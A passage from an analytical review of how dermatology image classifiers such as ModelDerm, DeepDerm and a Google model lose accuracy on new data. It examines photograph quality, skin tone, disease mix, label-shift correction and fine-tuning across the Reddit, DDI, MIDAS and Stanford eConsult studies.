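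| Edinburgh | 97.7% | 52.0% | 90.6% | 77.3% |
| Reddit | 67.5% | 77.0% | 44.7% | 91.8% |

In Edinburgh, the lower threshold flagged nearly all the cancers but also 393 of the 819 benign lesions. Much of this problem comes from the threshold, since the higher one worked considerably better. A hospital could find this out by first testing the program on its own patients. The Korean sensitivities were the team's targets, so they don't measure how well the program would do on new Korean patients.

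Changing the threshold would not make the program accurate on the Reddit images. At the lower threshold, it missed 40 of the 123 lesions that the specialists judged malignant and still flagged almost a quarter of the others. Raising the threshold reduced the false alarms but increased the missed cancers to 68. The mix of benign conditions can't explain the contrast with Edinburgh either. Benign growths make up about three quarters of the non-malignant Reddit images and all of the non-malignant Edinburgh images, which should, if anything, have made the Reddit images easier.

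### Why the scores fell on patients' photographs

Han and colleagues attribute the program's lower performance on Reddit to poor photographs, and its lower performance in Chile to diseases it had not been trained to recognize. Based on their own figures, both explanations seem incomplete.

On Reddit, the program's first choice was correct for 43.2% of the 787 adequate photographs, clearly more than the 32.9% for the 495 inadequate ones. But accuracy on the adequate photographs was still 11 points lower than on the Korean ones. Removing all the inadequate photographs would close only 4 points of the 15-point gap between Reddit and Korea. The AUC hardly depended on quality. It was 0.810 for adequate photographs and 0.784 for inadequate ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

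Photograph quality was more strongly linked to which lesions the program flagged. At the lower threshold, it flagged 63 of the 85 cancers in adequate photographs but only 20 of the 38 in inadequate ones. It also cleared a larger share of the benign lesions in inadequate photographs, so these photographs tended to get lower malignancy scores. Ink had the opposite effect in the Heidelberg experiment. Lower scores are more dangerous for someone with a melanoma because the program is more likely to miss it.

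The inadequate photographs themselves, rather than harder cases, were probably the problem for the program. The adequate and inadequate photographs showed different lesions, but the inadequate group was no harder for people. Six doctors looked at the same images, and their first diagnosis was right for 35.8% of the adequate photographs and 38.4% of the inadequate ones. However, the program's own quality filter had sorted the images, so "inadequate" may mean unlike the images the developers considered good, rather than too blurred for a person to read.

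In Chile, 35 of the 340 images (10.3%) showed diseases not among the program's 184, and the team counted them all as errors. Leaving them out would raise the accuracy of the program's first choice from 46.5% to about 52%, still below the 60.1% that dermatologists achieved on the whole set in an earlier study. Among the Reddit images, only 17 showed diseases missing from training, and leaving them out would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point.

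Some of the remaining loss may come from differences in the cases. The developers point out that hospital collections record the end of a long process. Someone notices a spot, decides to see a doctor, perhaps gets a referral and perhaps has a biopsy. Most cases drop out along the way, and no one keeps a picture of them. People post on the forum near the start of this process. Their pictures include spots that a doctor would dismiss at once, but may also include early cancers that don't yet look like the ones in hospital archives. Unlike a hospital collection, the forum cannot include a cancer that the person never noticed.

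The reference standard also changed, to a vote by the five specialists based on the photographs, what the person had written, and any test results. The program would have been marked correct if it repeated their mistake of calling a melanoma a mole, and marked wrong if it recognized a harmless mole that they suspected was cancer. Nobody knows which happened more often, because most of these lesions had no biopsy that the team could check.

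The differences in accuracy therefore can't come from using different programs. But the photographer, the patients, the choice of cases and the reference standard all changed between the Korean and Reddit images, and any of these could have contributed. The six doctors read only the Reddit images, so their accuracy can be compared with the program's on that set but not between settings. If they had read both sets and their accuracy had also fallen by 15 points, the likely reason would be harder cases or worse labels, whereas if it had stayed the same, the reason would more likely be how the program handles the photographs.

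The earlier tests are even harder to compare with these because the program changed. Its first choice was right for 29% of the American cancers in 2018 and 64.0% of the Edinburgh images in 2022, but by 2022 it had a different list of diagnoses and far more varied training images. Navarrete-Dechent, Liopyris and Marchetti (2021) summarize the field in the subtitle of *Multiclass artificial intelligence in dermatology*: "Progress but still room for improvement". Measuring this program's progress would require running the old and new versions on the same images.

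### Doctors and laypeople on the Reddit images

The study describes the program as equivalent to general physicians on the Reddit images. The six doctors were at the start of their careers: two in their first year after qualifying, two first-year residents in dermatology and plastic surgery, and two general physicians with one and three years of experience. Their first diagnosis was right for 36.8% of the images, against 39.2% for the program. With three attempts, the doctors reached 52.9% and the program 67.2%. No dermatologist took the test, apart from those who had decided the correct answers.

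The program seems to have identified malignancy better than the doctors, but the doctors' average scores understate their skill because some were much more cautious than others. Based on their first diagnoses, the doctors had an average sensitivity of 30.0% and a specificity of 90.8%, while the program had 44.7% and 91.8% at its higher threshold. To illustrate the problem with averaging, if one doctor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, and another has the reverse, their average is 67.5% on both measures. If suspicion follows a bell curve among both cancers and benign lesions, a single doctor of the same skill with intermediate caution would get about 76% on both.

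The study also recruited 32 laypeople, gave each of them about 40 images, and let them search the internet for around ten minutes per image. They named the right disease only 19.2% of the time, or 24.4% when allowed three answers. Their first answers had a sensitivity of 64.2% and a specificity of 66.0% for malignancy. The inexperienced doctors got 57.6% and 71.1% when all three of their diagnoses counted, so the two groups were about equally able to tell cancer from other conditions. At its lower threshold, the program had higher sensitivity and specificity than both groups, so it might be better than a web search for someone who would otherwise rely on one, although it would still have missed about a third of the cancers.

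## The Stanford test sets: skin tone, uncommon diagnoses and biopsied lesions

ModelDerm and the four other classifiers in DeGrave's audit all did poorly on DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images), a set of photographs from Stanford's clinics. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built the set. It reports that skin-cancer detection programs scored far lower on DDI than in their original tests, and lower on dark skin than on light skin. Most of the drop also appears on light skin, so the difference between skin tones doesn't explain most of it. That difference is also partly due to differences in disease.

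### How the team chose the lesions

DDI contains 656 clinical images of lesions that Stanford doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff usually took the pictures with a phone from about 15 cm away. A pathologist made every diagnosis, even for the benign lesions, which is rare in collections of clinical images. But the set includes only benign lesions that a doctor thought needed a biopsy.

The team graded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). For each lesion on type V or VI skin, they looked for one on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and within ten years in age. Both diagnoses had to fall within the same three years, because phone cameras improved over the decade. If no such lesion existed, they took one from a similar category, which kept the share of malignant lesions the same in both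 groups. They did not match the lesions on types III and IV.

The team counted a disease as uncommon if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people or, when no figure was available, if specialists judged it uncommon.

| Skin type | Benign lesions | Of these, common diseases | Malignant lesions | Of these, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 159 | 148 | 49 | 42 |
| III–IV | 167 | 153 | 74 | 65 |
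| V–VI | 159 | 140 | 48 | 16 |

The light and dark groups have almost the same share of cancers, but the types differ. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, whereas 32 of the 48 on dark skin were uncommon. The uncommon cancers in DDI include Kaposi sarcoma, tumours that have spread to the skin from elsewhere, and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that can look like eczema.

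### The overall drop

Daneshjou and colleagues tested ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a network they had trained on HAM10000. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs, and the team used the number of "malignant" votes as the dermatologists' score. The table gives the AUCs.

| Images | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 network | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Not tested |
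| All of DDI | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Common diseases, all types | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Common diseases, types I–II | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Common diseases, types V–VI | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

If each program had done as well on all of DDI as it did on the lightest skin, DeepDerm would have recovered 0.05 of the 0.32 it lost in AUC, and the HAM10000 network 0.05 of 0.25. ModelDerm would have recovered nothing, because its AUC on light skin was slightly below its overall AUC. By this rough measure, skin tone accounts for at most about a fifth of the drop.

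Uncommon diseases account for somewhat more of the loss than skin tone does. Leaving them out recovers 0.09 of ModelDerm's loss, 0.08 of DeepDerm's and 0.04 of the HAM10000 network's. These gains can't be added to those for skin tone, because two thirds of the uncommon cancers were on dark skin.

Even on common diseases and light skin, the three programs were 0.17 to 0.25 or so below their original scores. The choice of biopsied lesions probably explains part of this. The dermatologists' 0.80 on the same pictures suggests that these lesions were hard to judge from a photograph. (Three votes allow only four different scores, so many pairs are ties and the figure probably understates their skill a little.)

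Another part of the accuracy loss may come from the original tests. For DeepDerm, the team mixed images from five sources and held out a random fifth for testing. A program can raise its score on such a test by recognising an image's source, as with the pooled test in the chest X-ray study. The team tested the HAM10000 network on a random fifth of that collection, which has several pictures of some lesions.

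The networks' ranking makes image type a less convincing explanation for their loss of accuracy. The HAM10000 network had trained only on dermoscopic images, yet it had the highest AUC of the three on these clinical images. DeepDerm had trained on both types but did worst. Some of its training images came from Stanford, so an unfamiliar hospital is very unlikely to be the reason.

The change of image type may have done more harm to the HAM10000 network's threshold than to its ability to rank lesions. The team kept the threshold that had worked best on the network's original images, where the network found 68% of the cancers. On DDI, it found 6% of the cancers and correctly classified 99% of the benign lesions. It still ranked the DDI lesions better than chance, but nearly all their scores were below the threshold.

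### The difference between skin tones

All three programs had a lower AUC on dark skin than on light skin, by 0.09 to 0.15. When only common diseases were included, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, DeepDerm's stayed about the same and the HAM10000 network's shrank from 0.15 to 0.13. These common-disease figures are very uncertain because they include only 16 cancers on dark skin. The HAM10000 network's AUC of 0.62 on dark skin could plausibly be anything from 0.47 to 0.77, a range that includes its 0.75 on light skin.

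The dermatologists' AUC also fell on dark skin, from 0.75 to 0.62, and this gap also disappeared among common diseases. But a majority of them recognised only 62% of the common cancers on dark skin, compared with 93% on light skin, while correctly judging more of the benign lesions to be benign (79% against 61%). Among common diseases, they seem to have distinguished cancers from benign lesions equally well on both skin tones, but to have suspected cancer less readily on dark skin. If dermatologists labelled a training collection from photographs, they would label too many cancers on dark skin benign, and a program trained on it could learn to do the same.

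Across the whole set, two of the programs flagged a smaller share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin. ModelDerm flagged 12% compared with 41%, and DeepDerm flagged 23% compared with 69%. Both also flagged fewer benign lesions on dark skin, but DeepDerm still flagged a larger share of those (32%) than of the cancers.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked whether rulers and skin markings could explain DeepDerm's worse performance on dark skin. They ruled this out because DeepDerm was wrong more often on pictures with markings, and dark-skin pictures had fewer of them. This reasoning doesn't work for sensitivity. If markings raise scores, as ink did in the Heidelberg experiment, they cause more errors overall because most of the lesions are benign, but they also push more cancers over the threshold. Having fewer markings could therefore explain part of the fall in sensitivity from 69% to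 23% on dark skin. Comparing marked and unmarked cancers within each skin group would help settle this.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DDI-CoCo*, studied the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. They sampled three points on the lesion and three on normal skin nearby, averaged the colours and computed a contrast score with a formula designed to make web pages readable. The three networks they tested, all trained on ISIC 2019, did better on high-contrast pictures. The performance gap between light and dark skin was clear in the low-contrast half of the pictures and almost absent in the high-contrast half.

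About 45% of the pictures in both skin-tone groups were high-contrast, but low contrast seems to have reduced accuracy more on dark skin. This fits the idea that networks have trouble distinguishing a dark lesion from dark skin, though contrast also depends on the disease and the lighting. The uncommon cancers may have been concentrated among the low-contrast pictures of dark skin, which the study didn't check.

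Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) also tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They compared four networks on DDI and on SCIN, a collection made up mostly of conditions other than growths. The balanced accuracy of a network trained on skin cancer images fell from 0.62 on familiar diseases to 0.21 on SCIN's broad disease categories. On DDI, each network's best and worst skin groups differed by only 0.10 to 0.18. The worst group was not always the darkest, and for the cancer network it was the lightest.

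The study concludes that disease matters more than skin tone, which may well be right, but the two gaps aren't comparable. The DDI task has two possible answers and the SCIN task has seven, so guessing scores 0.50 on DDI and 0.14 on SCIN. SCIN also changes both the diseases and the type of picture. The study treats DDI's skin-tone groups as having broadly the same diagnoses, but the cancers differ between groups. With only 55 to 77 test images per group, the best and worst groups would differ by chance even if skin tone had no effect.

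### Fine-tuning and robust training

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the programs by continuing their training on some of the new images. They used 60% of DDI for training, 20% to choose the best version and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| Program | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
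| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap closed, and both programs overtook the dermatologists on dark skin. The team takes this as a sign that the programs had lacked diverse training images. But fine-tuning also trained them on Stanford's photographs, biopsied benign lesions and the uncommon cancers that made up most of the malignant cases on dark skin. Fine-tuning only on DDI's light-skin images and testing on dark skin would be a useful control. If most of the improvement remained, skin tone in the training images couldn't be the main reason for it.

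After fine-tuning, the AUCs were still well below the original 0.88 and 0.92. More than the roughly 390 training images might have helped, but the lesions may also be hard to diagnose from a photograph.

An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), tried three methods of making DeepDerm more robust without new images. The training images had no skin-tone labels, so the researchers used each image's source as a stand-in and divided the images into ten groups, one malignant and one benign for each of the five sources. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group the network performs worst on. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the average and spread of the network's internal numbers. CDANN trains a second network to identify an image's source, and trains the first to make that harder.

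The 2021 test used 440 images, nearly all from the lightest and darkest groups. The AUCs for the three methods are averages over five training runs.

| Training method | All images | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GroupDRO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| CDANN | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| CORAL | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

None of the methods narrowed the gap, and the later test on all 656 images gave a similar result. The researchers blame the training data rather than the methods. That is plausible, because balancing the sources can't help much if hardly any of them contain images of dark skin. The small overall gains also suggest that differences between the five sources were not DeepDerm's main problem, unless the methods failed to remove them.

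CORAL may also have made malignant and benign lesions harder to tell apart. The 2022 paper describes the method as making all pairs of groups similar, which, taken literally, includes pairs of malignant and benign groups.

### The same lesions at three distances

DDI has only clinical images, so it can't show how a program would have done on another kind of picture of the same lesion. Many of the same researchers built a second set that can. For *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (2024), Chiou, Omiye and colleagues recruited 796 patients between 2020 and 2023, 734 at Stanford and 62 at the Cleveland Clinic. They photographed most of the 1,290 lesions from 15 cm, from 30 cm and through a dermatoscope. The main analysis covers the 1,046 lesions that doctors biopsied. The Stanford images are public.

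The team ran four existing programs with their original thresholds. ADAE is the full 90-network program that won the 2020 ISIC competition, and the HCI model is a network trained on HAM10000. This DeepDerm is a different reconstruction from the one tested on DDI.

| Program and task | Images | Earlier result | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, melanoma or not | Dermoscopic | AUC 0.857, sensitivity 96.8% | AUC 0.82, sensitivity 96.9%, specificity 13.1% |
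| HCI, malignant lesions | Dermoscopic | Sensitivity 58.7%, specificity 93.3% | Sensitivity 58.2%, specificity 77.5% |
| ModelDerm, malignant or not | Clinical | AUC 0.86, sensitivity 62.7%, specificity 90.0% | AUC 0.68, sensitivity 46.8%, specificity 79.0% |
| DeepDerm, three categories | Both | Accuracy 72.1% | Accuracy 43.3% |

ADAE's drop in AUC was small partly because it was measured from 0.857, the result of an earlier prospective test on patients, which was already well below its AUC in internal tests. At its chosen threshold, ADAE kept its sensitivity high but flagged 87% of the lesions that were not melanoma. The developers meant it for lesions that a doctor already suspected of being melanoma, and many of the MIDAS lesions were of other kinds. Even among moles, melanomas and related growths, though, specificity was only 17%.

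ModelDerm's result helps with the question DDI left open. Its earlier score of 0.86 appears to come from a test in Seoul that also used biopsied lesions, so the fact that the lesions were biopsied can't explain the fall to 0.68. However, doctors in the two countries may biopsy different lesions, and the patients, diseases and photography also differed.

Chiou and colleagues describe the HCI model's overall accuracy of 84.2% as similar to the 80.3% in its original study. But the 84.2% seems to be an average over seven yes-or-no questions, one for each diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis makes only two of the seven answers wrong, so 84.2% corresponds to the right diagnosis on about 45% of images. This fits the model's reported average sensitivity of 43.3%.

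The paired pictures give the clearest evidence about photography. DeepDerm detected 17% of the malignant lesions in pictures taken from 30 cm, 30% in those from 15 cm and 37% in those taken through a dermatoscope. The lesions were essentially the same, so disease mix and skin tone can't explain the difference. Doubling the distance shrinks a lesion to a quarter of its area in the frame, and cropping the 30 cm pictures would show whether the smaller size caused the extra misses. Distance doesn't explain the low scores on DDI, because its pictures were also taken from about 15 cm.

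The dermatologists who examined the MIDAS patients told malignant from benign lesions with a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0%, based on their first diagnosis alone. All four programs misclassified every tested image of 27 lesions, mostly basal cell carcinomas and very early squamous cell carcinomas. The dermatologists were right about 14 of these lesions.

The skin-tone results in MIDAS were the opposite of those in DDI: ModelDerm was more accurate on types III to VI (78%) than on types I and II (59%). Chiou and colleagues suggest that the program's largely Korean training images may have helped. Accuracy also rises when more of the lesions are benign, but ModelDerm's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are cancers, was also slightly higher on darker skin (0.57 against 0.53). Only 16.8% of the patients had skin of types III to VI, so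 the set provides little evidence about the darkest skin.

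## Google's model at Stanford: disease mix against camera

The best argument against blaming the camera also comes from Stanford, but from a study of everyday skin complaints rather than biopsied lesions. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on cases from Stanford's eConsult system. Doctors at 22 clinics, mostly in primary care, use it to send photographs and a short history to a dermatologist. The researchers conclude that the model lost accuracy mainly because Stanford's patients had a different mix of diseases from its training data, and that who took the photograph mattered little. Google funded the study, and its employees helped analyse the results.

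The model takes up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient and gives a probability for each of 419 conditions. Its 41,290 training cases cover 204 main diagnoses. The study measures top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the model's first three. A panel of three dermatologists decided the right diagnosis from the same photographs and answers.

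The team analysed 2,250 of its initial 2,500 cases. Clinicians had taken the photographs in 1,681 of these, and patients in the other 569. The table compares the model with the Stanford dermatologists who originally answered the requests.

| Cases | Model | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 82.6% | Not tested |
| Internal test, resampled to Stanford's disease mix | 78.9% | Not tested |
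| Stanford, clinicians' photographs | 73.6% | 78.7% |
| Stanford, patients' photographs | 70.7% | 87.3% |
| Clinicians' photographs, resampled to the development data's mix | 83.6% | 77.3% |
| Patients' photographs, resampled to the development data's mix | 79.1% | 88.9% |

### The case for disease mix

The model lost 9 points of accuracy on clinicians' photographs and 12 on patients'. Moles, contact dermatitis and inflammatory conditions such as acne and eczema were much more common in the development data, while infections were more common at Stanford. When the team drew Stanford cases in the development data's proportions, the loss disappeared on clinicians' photographs and mostly disappeared on patients'. The resampled photographs still came from Stanford, so unfamiliar rooms and phones are unlikely to explain the loss that disappeared. The dermatologists' accuracy changed by less than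 two points on the resampled cases, which suggests those cases weren't simply easier.

The study may contain a second, accidental test of disease mix. To make room for rarer diseases, the team kept only 20% of the eczema cases and half of two other common groups, then adjusted the main results to correct for this. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) also posted a preprint that breaks down the model's accuracy on clinicians' photographs by skin tone. Every group scored between 62% and 71%, so the overall figure of 73.6% must have been calculated differently. Most likely, the breakdown leaves out the adjustment. If so, restoring the common diseases to their real shares raised accuracy by about 7 points on the same photographs.

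The model also did better when it could list more diagnoses. When it listed about six per case on average, the list included the right one for 84.6% of clinicians' cases and 82.5% of patients' cases. The right disease was therefore often ranked just below third, as one would expect if the model underestimated how common that disease is.

The team also looked for factors associated with the model's mistakes. The model did worse on cases where the panel disagreed, and better on growths, inflammatory conditions and hair disorders. Of the measures of photograph quality, only a large area of clothing or background was clearly associated with errors. Age, sex and skin tone were not clearly associated with errors either, though only 63 patients were recorded as having the darkest skin types, V and VI.

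### Resampling in both directions

Disease mix explains less of the loss when the comparison is reversed. When the team resampled the internal test set to match Stanford's disease mix, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.9%. By this measure, disease mix explains 3.7 points, or 41% of the loss on clinicians' photographs and 31% of the loss on patients'. Resampling the Stanford cases instead gives 10.0 points (111%) for clinicians' photographs and 8.4 points (71%) for patients'.

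Suppose 80% of patients at the training clinic have eczema and 20% have an infection, while patients at the new clinic are split evenly between the two.

| Where the model works | Eczema recognised | Infections recognised | Accuracy with 80% eczema | Accuracy with 50% eczema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clinic | 90% | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| New clinic | 88% | 50% | 80.4% | 69% |

The model's accuracy falls 17 points, from 86% at the training clinic to 69% at the new one. Accuracy at the training clinic would fall by 6 points with the new clinic's disease mix, while accuracy at the new clinic would rise by 11.4 points with the training clinic's mix. The 5.4-point difference arises mainly because infections are both more common at the new clinic and harder for the model to recognise there, and neither change alone would have caused that loss.

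If the model recognised each disease equally well in both places, the two directions would agree, apart from chance. The disagreement therefore suggests that something besides the mix changed at Stanford, and that it hurt accuracy most on the diseases that are more common there. The cause could be the photography, or that primary care doctors ask for help with their harder cases. Or the matching may have been too coarse. The published paper describes matching the development data to Stanford's over 11 broad categories (29 in the preprint). One of these, infections, includes everything from ringworm to scabies, so a model could do worse on Stanford's infections because they were different infections.

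*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among several causes with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages each cause's effect over every order of introducing the causes, so that the parts add up to the total. With only two causes, disease mix and everything else, the share for disease mix is the average of its effect when introduced first and its effect when introduced second. Disease mix then accounts for about 6.9 of the 9.0 points lost on clinicians' photographs (roughly three quarters) and 6.1 of the 11.9 lost on patients' photographs (roughly half).

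These shares are rough. The team drew 500 cases for each resampled Stanford set from only 569 patients' cases, so they must have used some repeatedly to change the mix much. Accuracy on the resampled patients' photographs could plausibly be between 72.9% and 84.5%, a range as wide as about 190 separate cases would give. The paper reports an internal score of 82.6% on 1,000 cases, with a plausible range of 81.9% to 91.6%. That range should be about 80% to 85%, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. If the real internal score was higher than 82.6%, resampling the Stanford cases leaves more of the loss unexplained.

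### Clinicians' photographs and patients' photographs

The model's scores on clinicians' and patients' photographs differed by only 2.9 points, which could be due to chance, but the two groups of cases weren't alike. In *Differences between Patient and Clinician Submitted Images*, Rikhye, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that patients' photographs were more often blurred and more often included large areas other than skin. Patients also tended to send more pictures. Clinicians' photographs after 2020 more often showed growths, older people and darker skin.

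The patients' cases were probably easier, since the dermatologists did 8.6 points better on them, but the model did 2.9 points worse. It was 5 points behind the dermatologists on clinicians' photographs and 17 behind on patients'. After resampling to match the disease mixes, it was 6 points ahead on clinicians' photographs and 10 behind on patients'. Resampling widened the gap between the two kinds of photograph, from 2.9 to 4.5 points for the model and from 8.6 to 11.6 for the dermatologists, whereas according to the paper's abstract it reduced the differences. The model still did relatively badly on patients' photographs once the mixes matched, so disease mix can't easily explain the problem.

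The cases on which all three panel members agreed have the most reliable diagnoses, so an effect of photography should be easiest to see there. On these, the model got 82% right with clinicians' photographs and 72% with patients', while the dermatologists got 92% and 95%. Given the number of cases, the model's true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points. On the less clear cases, its scores for the two kinds of photograph differed by only about a point. Disease mix may still explain part of the gap on the clear cases, because the team didn't match the mix within them and the model is better at growths, which clinicians photographed more often.

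Photographing the same condition in several ways avoids this problem, as the paired tests with ink and scale bars did. In *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, Saade, Khoury and colleagues (2025) used this method with 360 patients in Beirut, though they tested doctors rather than a program. Each patient took photographs unaided, then again after brief advice on lighting, focus and framing. A dermatology resident then took a third set in a well-lit room. Separate groups of dermatologists and residents judged the sets. The team compared their answers with the diagnosis three doctors had agreed on in the clinic. The answers matched for 79% of the unaided photographs, 84% of those taken after advice and 87% of the resident's.

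Poor photography therefore lowered these readers' scores by about 8 points, and a little advice recovered 5 of them. At Stanford, the dermatologists did better on patients' photographs, so the difference between the cases must have outweighed any harm from poor photography. That difference could also have hidden a similar loss for the model.

The Stanford study may also understate the effect of photography. As with the Reddit images, the experts diagnosed from the photographs, so any mistake the model shared with them counted as correct, including mistakes caused by blur. In Beirut, the doctors who set the reference diagnosis had examined the patient.

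The team also excluded 12 cases that the panel couldn't diagnose, some because of poor photographs and others for reasons such as a condition the model doesn't cover. Even if all 12 had been patients' photographs and the model had got every one wrong, its score on that group would have fallen only from 70.7% to about 69%. Twelve is surprisingly few, given that *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a review, cites studies in which 10% to 40% of patients' photographs were of low quality. Many of those would still be good enough for a diagnosis. A doctor can also ask for a better picture before sending a case to a specialist, but people who use an app at home have nobody to do that.

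The study also excluded 79 cases that had photographs from both the patient and the clinic, because they fitted neither group. These cases were its best chance to separate the effect of the camera from that of disease mix. Running the model separately on the two sets of photographs would have shown how often its answer changed with the photographer for the same patient.

The study is also a limited test of the camera's effect. Clinicians took their photographs with phones, as patients did, and according to the preprint, the model's training images already included dermoscopic pictures and photographs taken by users. Only about 10% of the Stanford cases had a record of the camera model, and in those the team saw no appreciable difference between camera models. The results therefore give more support for using one classifier on both clinicians' and patients' phone photographs than for moving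 a classifier from one type of device to another.

### Correcting predictions for a new disease mix

If disease mix is the problem, there is a remedy that doesn't require retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Multiply the model's probability for each disease by that disease's share in the new clinic, and divide by its share in the training data. Then divide each result by their total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

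corrected probability of disease i = pᵢ × (newᵢ / oldᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [pⱼ × (newⱼ / oldⱼ)]

Suppose a model is trained on data from a clinic where eczema is common, then used at one where half of all patients have ringworm, a fungal infection. The second column shows the model's probabilities for one picture.

| Disease | Model's probability | Old share | New share | Probability × new ÷ old | Corrected probability |
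|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 55% | 60% | 30% | 0.275 | 19% |
| Psoriasis | 25% | 30% | 20% | 0.167 | 12% |
| Ringworm | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1.000 | 69% |

The three products add up to 1.442, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Ringworm moves from third place to first. The same picture is now more likely to show ringworm than eczema, because ringworm is much more common in the new clinic.

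The correction is useful even when the training clinic and the new one see the same patients. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that training data often contain more of a rare disease than any real clinic would see.

The formula assumes that each disease produces the same range of pictures in both places and that only the diseases' shares differ. A new camera breaks this assumption, and so does a clinic that refers only its difficult eczema cases. Suppose the lamp in the new clinic makes rashes look redder, raising the ringworm probability in the example from 5% to 20%. With the old lamp, the corrected probabilities would have been 42% for eczema and 32% for ringworm. With the new lamp, the corrected probability of ringworm is 69%. The correction multiplies the ringworm probability by five before rescaling, so it turns a modest error caused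 by the lamp into a high-probability wrong diagnosis.

The formula also can't correct for a disease with no training cases, because that disease's old share is zero. Scars and eczema, which were missing from the 2019 ISIC training images, would be as much of a problem as before. When there are only two possible answers, such as melanoma and nevus, the correction can't change the AUC either. It multiplies the odds by the same number for every picture, which moves cases across the threshold but leaves their ranking the same.

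A clinic may not know what share of its cases each disease makes up. Saerens and colleagues estimate these shares from the model's predictions. They start with the training shares, correct every prediction, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new shares, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. They tested this on artificial data with a network trained on two equal classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%.

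This works only if the model's probabilities are reliable. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that the model must be well calibrated and reasonably accurate on the new cases. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating it first on held-out training data. But the skin classifiers Young's team calibrated this way were still overconfident on new pictures. If a new camera makes every rash look more like ringworm, the method will also overestimate how common ringworm is.

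*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a way to classify a shift as a change in disease shares, a change in the images (acquisition shift), or both. The distinction matters in practice because, according to the paper, automatic corrections for acquisition shift can work well but fail when the disease shares have changed.

### Adapting the model to Stanford

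Rikhye and colleagues tried four ways of adapting their model. They set aside 20% of the Stanford cases, about 450, for adaptation and tested every version on the rest. The table also includes a comparison with randomly chosen Stanford cases.

| Version | Local data it used | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| 1. Recalibrate the scores | Diagnosed Stanford cases | 76.8% | 77.8% |
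| 2. Resample the training data to Stanford's mix, retrain and recalibrate | Stanford's disease shares and diagnosed cases | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Add random Stanford cases and retrain | Photographs with diagnoses | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| 3. Add mainly Stanford cases of diseases uncommon in training, and retrain | Photographs with diagnoses | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| 4. Use the same cases as in 3, but retrain only the last layer | Photographs with diagnoses | 84.8% | 83.4% |
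| Version 4 with recalibration | Photographs with diagnoses | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Dermatologists | | 77.8% | 86.8% |

The first method gained 4 points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients'. The paper says that the method needs only the expected disease shares and that the model had no prior exposure to Stanford images, but this doesn't match its description of the method. The team used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They found the temperatures by comparing the model's scores with the diagnoses on the 20% of Stanford cases they had set aside. A clinic that copied this would need several hundred cases with diagnoses, not just the expected disease shares.

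Dividing all the scores by the same temperature leaves their order unchanged, so it can't affect top-3 accuracy. The gain of 4 to 8 points must therefore come from using different temperatures for different conditions, as the preprint describes. But these temperatures could correct for anything that distorted the scores at Stanford, including the photography, so the gain can't be attributed to disease mix alone. The formula from Saerens and colleagues would have been a better test because it adjusts the scores using only each condition's share of cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* describes a workflow that also needs only an estimate of the expected shares.

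The third method provides better evidence. The random cases and the chosen ones came from the same Stanford clinics, so the model could learn what Stanford photographs look like from either set. On clinicians' photographs, the random cases added less than 2 points and the chosen ones added 11. If unfamiliar photography had been the main problem, the random cases should have helped much more. On patients' photographs, however, the random cases added 7 points and the chosen ones 10 or 11. Random cases gave most of the benefit there, so unfamiliar photography may have mattered more.

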